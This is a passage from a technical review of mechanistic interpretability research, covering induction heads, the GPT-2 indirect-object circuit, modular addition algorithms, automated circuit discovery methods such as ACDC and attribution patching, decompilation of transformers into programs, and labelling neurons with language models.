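A model that continues repeated text should predict B after the first text and D after the second. Suppose that a single head in a one-layer model tries to do this by attending to the right letter and copying it. The head gives each earlier position a score s, and softmax turns the scores into weights w, so that

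w(B) / w(D) = exp(s(B) − s(D))

Each score depends only on the vector at the last position and the vector at the earlier one. In a one-layer attention-only model, these vectors contain only a token and its position. The last token is A in both texts, B is always second and D is always fourth, so both scores are the same in the two texts. A head that attends more to B than to D in the first text must therefore do the same in the second, where it should attend more to D. To avoid this, the vector at B's position would have to include which token came before B, and only an attention head in an earlier layer could have moved that information there. This is why an induction head can't exist in a one-layer attention-only model.

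One-layer models can imitate induction in special cases. Many tokenisers encode " Ralph" with a space in front as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Because the single token " Ralph" contains the whole pattern, a head can attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

An earlier head can change where a later head attends by changing the later head's queries or keys. The measurement indicated that it changed the keys, so the key at B's position includes the first-layer head's record that the preceding token was A. Elhage and colleagues note that some models could use a second algorithm, which does arithmetic on positions, so the architecture limited the possible explanations but did not determine which was correct.

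Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which token usually follows another are no help. The heads still attended to the right places. If the explanation is right, two of the matrices involved should also roughly map tokens to themselves: the one that matches the current token with its earlier copy, and the one that copies the attended token to the output. Such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive. For every induction head, the eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive. The researchers considered whether this test was circular, because they had selected the heads by the magnitude of one of these matrices. They concluded that it was not, since a matrix can be large in magnitude without having positive eigenvalues.

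Chris Olah, a co-author, later reported a bug in the software behind the original measurement. The software had computed a different quantity, which happens to be large when a previous-token head feeds an induction head and to filter out other connections. The corrected diagram still shows the key connection, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug seems to have made the pattern easier to notice. The explanation still held because the later tests didn't rely on that diagram.

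In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, which they define as better prediction of tokens late in a text than of tokens near its start. The hypothesis came from the mechanism, since a head that matches identical tokens might also match similar ones, and so continue patterns as well as literal repetitions. Because weights are hard to analyse in larger models, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

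Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most in-context learning also appeared. Architecture changes that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when in-context learning improved. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers rate the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models.

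### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, started from a behaviour instead. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, it gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The team chose the task partly because people can easily say how to do it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They therefore had the outline of an algorithm from the start, and had to find out whether and how the network carried it out.

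They used path patching, one connection at a time, to trace the computation backwards from the output. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes (the S in "S-inhibition" stands for "subject"):

| Class | Where the heads attend | Proposed role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | From each token to the one before it | Record "John" at the token after the first "John" |
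| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Record where the first "John" was |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last token to the second "John" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
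| Negative name mover heads | From the last token to names | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Varies from head to head | Copy the name if the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly increased the lead of "Mary" over "John". On average, these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention, so the researchers proposed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they passed many names through the heads' OV matrices. The original name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

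The researchers then had to explain why these heads attended to "Mary" and not "John". No position in GPT-2 receives information from later ones, so the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" can't reflect that "John" will occur again. The explanation therefore had to lie in the query at the last token. Four earlier heads affected this query, and when the researchers patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Further experiments showed that these four heads pass on the position of the first "John", although they attend mainly to the second. Since only attention heads move information between positions, some other head must already have brought the first "John"'s position to the second.

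Wang and colleagues continued the search from there and found four more heads. Two attended to the first "John", and two to the token after it. They recognised the second pattern from published work on induction heads. Because an induction head depends on a previous-token head, they looked for one and found two. They then tested what information the duplicate token heads (the first pair) and the induction heads pass on. Patching these heads from sentences with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching them from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8%.

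Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly. They disabled all the name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads, and the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5% because eight other heads had taken over. The three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect backup heads, and the team could only guess that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

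Wang and colleagues did not know why the S-inhibition heads in their circuit attend where they do, or how the induction heads' output comes to indicate a position. They speculated that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. They left the MLP layers out of the study, although the model could not do the task when every MLP layer after the first was disabled. The circuit kept 87% of the model's lead, but a simpler one without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, most of the original lead.

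The explanation led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. In sentences with a second "Mary", it preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra name was "John". Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

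### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these pairs, but it learned to answer the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

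According to the paper's list of contributions, Tom Lieberum found "surprising periodicity" inside the model, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm. As the input numbers increase, the attention scores and neuron activations rise and fall in waves. The standard tool for studying waves is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector. Only 6 of 56 frequencies were significantly present, and the later parts of the network used 5 of those 6.

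Waves have a well-known connection with modular addition. If the numbers lie around a circle, as on a clock face, adding b means turning by b steps. Each number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step. Two trigonometric identities then give the point for the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

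Take 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock, where w is 30°. The angle for 9 is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The angle for 5 is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give

cos: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock, and 9 + 5 = 14 is indeed 2 modulo 12.

The network must also turn this point into a score for every possible answer c. A third identity does so:

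cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. This step suits the architecture because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so the network's final matrices can compute the score by multiplying by constants and adding. The attention and MLP layers, which can perform nonlinear operations, must compute the products of cosines and sines in the earlier identities.

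The algorithm also explains why the network uses several frequencies. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer at any one frequency scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets this score, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, so its total is clearly the highest when the network adds up the scores.

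Nanda and colleagues tested the hypothesis in several ways. A simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency described 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values increased the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output harmed the model, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. An explanation that resembled the activations only by chance would probably fail these tests.

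### When experts disagree

Nanda's explanation was right for his network but not for every network that does the same task. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues described a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza, and called the one Nanda had found the Clock. The Clock turns one point by the angle of the other, while the Pizza adds the two points' coordinates. On the twelve-hour clock, the sum for 9 and 5 points towards 7, which is half of 14, and the network in effect doubles this angle. The sum for 9 and 3 is zero because the points are opposite each other, so it gives no information about the answer. Researchers can therefore distinguish the algorithms by checking whether the logits depend on the distance between the two inputs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that training settings can determine which kind of mechanism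 a network learns.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues sought to generalise Nanda's explanation of modular addition to other groups, using existing mathematics. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as turns of a clock hand or ways of shuffling five cards. The Fourier transforms in Nanda's account are specific to modular addition, as the paper observes. But a turn can also be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying the matrices for two turns gives the matrix for the combined turn. Other groups have matrices, called representations, that behave the same way. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks convert each input operation into such a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the product with every possible answer. For modular addition, the comparison yields 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

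In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards and proposed an explanation based on cosets. One coset consists of all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. If one shuffle does this and the next moves the third card to fifth place, then together they move the top card to fifth place. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle, with no need to multiply matrices. The two teams drew on different parts of group theory, which shaped the mechanisms they could propose. Stander and colleagues called it "incredibly difficult" to be confident of one's conclusions even in such a simple setting. The later account by Wu and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, only partly reconciled the two explanations.

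In 2025, researchers were still looking for a common account of how different networks do modular addition. Earlier studies had found that fully connected networks with one hidden layer use every possible frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* nevertheless argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation of exactly how two-layer fully connected networks use their Fourier features to get the right answer, and why training produces those features so reliably. Three years after Nanda's explanation, experts with complete access to very small networks were still working out the details of how they add.

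### Casper's case for automating hypotheses

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2023 that the field was avoiding its hardest problem, generating good hypotheses about mechanisms. He thought this was hard because it resembles writing a program from examples or translating one programming language into another. Experts had managed it by choosing toy tasks with trivial solutions, but people use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program. Casper expected the failures of advanced systems to have mechanisms that are just as hard to guess. Expert effort also doesn't scale to large networks. He concluded that automating hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability that the AI safety community should prioritise at that point. He didn't reject the existing explanations, and thought Nanda and colleagues had left little room for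 doubt about theirs.

Some of the evidence supports him. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a task with an algorithm that people could understand. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, because not all of them have analytical algorithms. When Nanda reviewed *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, his first write-up of the modular addition work, he acknowledged that interpretability was unusually easy there because the model was small and the task was clean.

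However, an expert who knows how to do a task may not know how a network does it. The obvious way to add modulo 113 is to add normally and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network used a different algorithm, which Nanda's review describes as unexpected. Casper's argument also does not account for the difference between a whole task and its parts. Nobody could write a conventional program that predicts text as well as GPT-2 small does, yet researchers have worked out what some of its heads do. Induction heads also appear in much larger models, up to 13 billion parameters in the work that Nanda described on AXRP.

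Casper's point about effort is harder to answer, and the researchers he criticised largely agreed with it. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis had required significant manual effort and that larger models seemed to need automated methods. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. Some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complicated behaviour.

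One reader replied in the comments that full automation is too high a bar, given how useful human thinking is. The reader argued that researchers should instead combine human labour with computation so that the labour stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. With logarithmic growth, a network of a trillion parameters would need only 50% more labour than one of a hundred million. Researchers could meet this standard by writing a test once and having a program apply it to every head, but not by naming heads one by one, because that work grows with the number of heads. Nanda's example on AXRP was the previous-token head, which a program can find in any model by measuring how much each head attends to the previous token.

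But somebody had to think of previous-token heads before anyone could write that test, so the reply depends on how many new kinds of mechanism larger networks contain. A small number of experts might keep up if most components are variations on a few dozen known roles, but they will fall behind, even with perfect testing software, if every increase in size brings many new roles. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

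In early 2023, Nanda said he could give few productive parts of his work to a Python program, let alone to a language model such as GPT-3. Since then, researchers have written algorithms that search for circuits, used language models to label neurons and features, and built agents that run their own experiments. They have also used experts' explanations as test cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the indirect-object task partly because its findings could be compared with the published circuit. Such comparisons are less informative when a language model proposes the explanation, since it may have learned the published answer in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 described the name movers and S-inhibition heads and cited earlier work on the circuit, wrongly attributing that work to Anthropic.

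## Finding circuits and programs by algorithm

Much of the work of finding the indirect-object circuit was repetitive. Wang and colleagues worked backwards through the model, patching one connection at a time and measuring the effect on the output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated these steps with an algorithm.

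"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" describes circuit research as three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric for it. They then decide which units to study, such as attention heads or single neurons. Finally, they repeatedly patch activations to remove every connection that the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the third step, so researchers still have to work out what each remaining component does.

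### ACDC

A researcher gives ACDC a graph of the network, a set of prompts, a set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. The nodes of the graph are components, and an edge joins each component to every later one that can take in its output. ACDC starts with all the edges and visits the nodes in order from output to input. For every edge that enters a node, it follows the same routine:

1. Replace the value that the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
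2. Measure how far the output now is from the full model's output.
3. If this distance has grown by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

The usual distance is the KL divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [ P(t) / Q(t) ]

where P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability that the reduced graph gives to it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

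The threshold limits the error that each deletion adds, but not the total error. With τ = 0.01, ACDC could delete a hundred edges that each add 0.009 and end up 0.9 away from the full model. A lower threshold keeps more edges, and the researcher has to decide how many to accept.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already mapped by hand. One was the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is valid. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the handmade circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in the handmade circuit, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it.

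On the indirect-object task, one ACDC run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers. An algorithm that selects heads to keep the logit difference high tends to drop those that work against the right answer, because the score improves without them. With KL divergence and a very low threshold, ACDC found the negative name movers, along with many heads that nobody had documented.

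ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated the edges in a published circuit from the other edges over a range of thresholds. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Network and task | Corrupted values, KL | Corrupted values, task's own metric | Zeros, KL | Zeros, task's own metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
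| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Four-layer model, Python docstrings | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Tracr network, reversing a list | – | 0.20 | – | 1.00 |

Patching with zeros gives a perfect score on the Tracr network, whose circuit is known for certain, but a near-chance score on the indirect-object task. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no published circuit to compare with, so they can't tell from the result which settings were right. Conmy and colleagues point out that the published circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the people who mapped them reported gaps in their own understanding.

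Researchers have also used ACDC to study a behaviour without a known circuit, GPT-2 small's choice of gendered pronouns. It helped to show that the model relies on some surprising token positions, which gave researchers something to explain that they had not thought to look for.

### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of every edge from a few runs in total:

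effect ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

Here z is the activation on the clean prompt, z* is the activation on the corrupted prompt, and ∇M is the gradient, the rate at which the metric M changes with the activation. Syed and colleagues found in 2023 that ranking edges by this estimate outperformed ACDC.

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes at a constant rate between z and z*. Suppose the metric is the output of a neuron that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the corrupted prompt raises the neuron's input from −1 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 3, so the true effect is 3. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the edge seems to have no effect. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. At −0.6, 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6, the gradients are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.8,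 which gives an estimate of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the gradient changes.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. One of the two scores is the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task for all four language models, the largest being Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On the harder science questions, it scored 0.22 for Llama 3.1, slightly worse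 than plain attribution patching at 0.18.

Measuring each edge's effect exactly worked less well than expected. It scored 0.02 for indirect objects on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. On a network with a known circuit, it identified the right edges less well than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues had given the exact method fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain these results. They also note that it tests each edge alone, and removing several together can have a quite different effect, as it did with the backup heads. Gradient methods have the same weakness. Other methods learn which edges to keep by adjusting all of them at once, but the one that Mueller and colleagues tested did not perform best either.

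Later work has mostly refined the leading methods. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explores ways to combine several of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in two of the best methods with another rule, RelP, and reports that RelP works well for edges on Llama 3.1.

People still have to make many decisions before any of these methods can run. Mueller and colleagues chose the tasks, the corrupted inputs and the metric in advance, and they stress that the corrupted input largely defines the task. They also had to split faithfulness into two scores, because some researchers want only the components that help with a task, while others want every component that affects it, including heads that hurt performance. The choice between these scores depends on what the explanation is for, so an algorithm can't make it.

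### Attribution graphs

A circuit of heads and layers is hard to interpret when each component does many things. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced connections between features instead. They trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which computes the layers' outputs from sparse features. For each prompt, they fixed the attention patterns at their values in the original model and added an error term for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and a program can calculate it. The result is an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt's words through the active features to the predicted token.

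Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the published diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "say Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

People made that diagram from a much larger graph of numbered features, which the program had produced and pruned. They looked at the texts that activate each feature, named the features and grouped those with similar roles, so "Texas" stands for several features that somebody judged to belong together. Anthropic estimated that this work takes a few hours even for a prompt of some tens of words, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried. Some researchers have since had language-model agents read these graphs instead.

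Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by asking that same question about the name movers.

### Telling positions apart

Wang and colleagues also tracked where in the sentence each head acted. Automatic methods usually add up a connection's scores over all positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show that this can hide or misrank important connections. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, although it matters at both. A connection with a small effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On the indirect-object task, 17% of the top-ranked 1% of connections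 changed when the researchers stopped scores of opposite sign from cancelling, compared with only 4% when they switched to a different sample of prompts.

Scoring each position separately is easy if every prompt has the same length. Otherwise, somebody must decide which positions correspond. For example, "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" plays the same part as "Black Plague" would in another prompt, but "Black Plague" is longer. Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into spans, such as the subject or the start year, and treat each span as a single position. Dividing prompts well requires some idea of how the network does the task, which until then had come from experts.

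Haklay and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to divide the prompts into spans. It drafted three divisions from different samples of the prompts, merged them, and then assigned each prompt's tokens to spans. They also tried GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but these made too many invalid assignments. In one version, the language model also received a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the studied network's output.

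For the war prompts, Claude without the mask put all four digits of the start year in one span. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human designers had done. The task calls for this division because the answer depends on the last two. Circuits found with the mask reproduced the full model's predictions about as well as circuits from human-designed spans on all three tasks that Haklay and colleagues studied, in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. They did slightly better for indirect objects in Llama, possibly because the human designers had made their spans for GPT-2.

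In this small case, a language model replaced expert judgement inside a search. It succeeded fully only when it had measurements from the network, and people still chose the tasks, prompts and metrics. Researchers can also check a division into spans quickly by measuring faithfulness, but few expert judgements can be checked so quickly.

### Explanations in the form of code

A circuit lists parts and connections, whereas a program also states what happens at each step. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract Python programs from small recurrent networks. Such a network takes in a list one item at a time and carries everything it remembers in a vector called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

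1. Train networks of various sizes on the task and look for the smallest that is always right.
2. Simplify its weights by transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged.
3. Collect its hidden states and look for clusters that could encode bits or whole numbers.
4. Write the network's behaviour as a table over those bits or numbers, and search for the shortest formula that fits the table.
5. Insert the formula into a ready-made Python loop.

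In one example, a network adds two binary numbers digit by digit. Its roughly 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, as two bits would produce. One bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. If s is the sum of the two incoming digits and the old carry, the new digit is s % 2 (the remainder after division by 2) and the new carry is s > 1. MIPS needs no built-in rule for carrying, but it must match each cluster to a pair of bits, which it does by trying every assignment. Two bits allow 4! = 24 assignments and three allow 8! = 40,320, but four allow more than 20 trillion.

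MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given example inputs and outputs but not the network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and neither solved 19. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. Michaud and colleagues also left out every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and they chose many of the tasks to suit the type of network. Still, MIPS proposed an algorithm for about half of the tasks without suggestions from a person or a language model.

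RASP is the natural target language for decompiling transformers. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to compile many RASP programs into transformer weights, then trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were equivalent to the originals. However, it was trained only on compiled weights, so the results don't show whether it would work on transformers trained from data.

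In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) study small transformers that learned their tasks by ordinary training. The models have one, two or four layers and use vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. The method first translates the whole network into a program in a dialect called D-RASP, with a separate variable for every path through the network. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale each vector, can be replaced by a linear operation. The program has 56 lines for a one-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model of the same task.

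The method then deletes whatever the output doesn't need and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations from a library. Both of those programs shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and output the commonest. For a model that copies strings without repeated tokens, the core of the extracted program amounts to this:

1. At each position, store the preceding token.
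2. Find the position whose stored token equals the current token, and take the token there.
3. Predict that token.

This is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues had worked out by hand.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if a short program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks they obtained a network that handled the longer strings, and extraction succeeded for all eight but failed for the other three. Among 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets), 14 networks handled the longer strings. Extraction succeeded for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three. Huang and colleagues infer that networks which fail on longer inputs probably contain no short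 program. That is plausible, but a failed extraction can't prove it, because the method can also fail on a network that does contain a short program. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a language model, though Huang and colleagues suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular subtasks.

### What each language takes for granted

Each method can return only explanations that its language can express, so some of the expert's work is built into the language. ACDC's graph represents the network's wiring, which rules out explanations where an early layer uses the output of a later one, but the graph can't describe what a component computes.

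MIPS assumes that the hidden state holds all of the network's memory, which is exactly true of a recurrent network. It also assumes that the hidden state encodes bits or whole numbers, which is a guess about what training produces. It builds its formulas for whole numbers from ten basic operations. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied stores numbers as points on circles, which neither encoding would fit.

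D-RASP contains the most architectural knowledge. Its attention operation uses softmax, as a real attention head does, whereas some other dialects use an idealised version. Huang and colleagues prove that a D-RASP program exists for every GPT-2-style transformer that meets their condition on normalisation. The hypothesis space therefore always contains a correct program for these networks, so van Fraassen's worry that the true explanation is missing from the list doesn't arise. However, this program may have 16 million lines.

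The programs are readable largely because of the library, which people wrote. Two of its entries, "attend to the preceding position" and "attend to the matching token", make up nearly all of the induction circuit. The method found by itself that the copying network combines them, but experts had already identified both. For the sorting task, the library lacked a suitable entry, and the method returned a short program containing an unexplained operation. The researchers fed sample inputs to the operation and found that it turned a preference spread across several numbers into a definite choice of one.

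### When several answers fit

Suppose that heads A and B can each do a job alone, and that τ is 0.1. If ACDC tests A first, B takes over and the distance grows by only 0.02, so ACDC deletes A. Removing B would then increase the distance by 0.9, so ACDC keeps B. If it tests B first, it deletes B and keeps A. Both circuits are equally small and faithful, and neither shows that the network has a backup. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing changed their results.

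In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to examine every possibility and found that circuits and algorithms don't match one to one. The networks computed logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is on". A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same output for every input, so telling them apart requires looking at the network's internal values. Even with complete access to those values, the researchers could not single out one explanation, whether they started from the circuit or from the algorithm.

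A better search won't solve this, because the competing answers satisfy the same criteria equally well. Stricter criteria can help. In the example of A and B, the completeness check that Wang and colleagues used rejects both small circuits and leaves only the one with both heads. Removing B, for instance, ruins the circuit that contains only B but hardly affects the full network. In larger cases, there is no guarantee that a single candidate will remain. The result also comes from tiny networks, and nobody can list every circuit of a language model to see how many would pass. Program extraction can be ambiguous in the same way. Huang and colleagues report that changing how heavily the method penalises long programs can change the program it returns, though the results are often similar in practice.

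### The cost of an exact search

A graph with 32,000 edges has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits. ACDC avoids checking them all by testing each edge once and never reconsidering a deletion, so it may miss a smaller circuit that works just as well. To find out whether a better algorithm could avoid this problem, Adolfi and colleagues analysed many versions of circuit search in 2025 for networks made only of MLP layers. They proved that, on standard assumptions, many versions have no efficient solution. For many, it is also hard to guarantee a circuit that is even close to the best one.

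The proofs concern the worst case over all possible weights. Training may produce networks that are much easier to search, but there is no proof of that. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest problems are easy. If the edges are deleted one by one, in any order, the behaviour is intact at the start and gone at the end, so at some point a single deletion breaks it. By repeatedly halving the range, a program can find such a point among 32,000 edges in about 15 tests. The circuit just before that deletion contains at least one edge it can't do without. This is a weak guarantee, since the other edges may all be useless.

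Approximate methods offer no guarantee but often give good results. Scores on MIB show that gradient methods can find small circuits that behave much like the full model, at least on the benchmark's tasks. The scores don't show how much smaller such a circuit could be.

Sun and Toneva suggest interpreting a small network instead of searching a large one, if both use the same algorithm. They compared models on the indirect-object task, where earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Their similarity score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. It also matched Pythia's 160-million-parameter model with its 2.8-billion-parameter one. To make the comparison, though, they altered components that the earlier studies had found to lie outside the circuits, so their method relied on an earlier search of the large networks.

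### Statistical tests of circuits

An algorithm that always returns a circuit will do so even when the network contains none. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running ACDC and two rival methods on a network whose weights they had scrambled, which destroys whatever it had learned. The circuits from all three methods matched the trained network's output much better than the scrambled one's, so the results depended on what the network had learned. But the two rivals could still find subnetworks that partly matched the scrambled network's output, especially when they patched with zeros.

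Shi and colleagues developed a fuller set of tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). If a circuit is equivalent to the full model, it should do better than the model on about half of the prompts and worse on the rest. If it is minimal, removing any of its edges should have a larger effect than removing a randomly added, irrelevant edge. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that people had deliberately built into networks met the criteria, but those discovered in trained transformers did so only to varying degrees.

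A circuit that fails a test of exact equivalence may still be useful. With enough prompts, the test will reject any circuit that differs from the model even slightly, as every circuit that leaves out most of a language model does. For such circuits, it is more useful to test whether they do better than random circuits of a similar size, as Shi and colleagues also did. But a circuit can pass that test easily and still omit much of what the model does.

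## Labelling neurons and features with a language model

A circuit can pass all of these tests even if nobody knows what its parts do. Someone still has to describe each part, but one SAE can have millions of features, far too many to describe by hand. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for this. In the basic single-pass procedure, a program collects texts that activate a neuron or feature and shows them to a language model, which writes a short description, the label. A model then scores the label by using it to predict where the neuron or feature is active.

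### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how they did it:

1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and select the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly. Show these to GPT-4 with the activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation.
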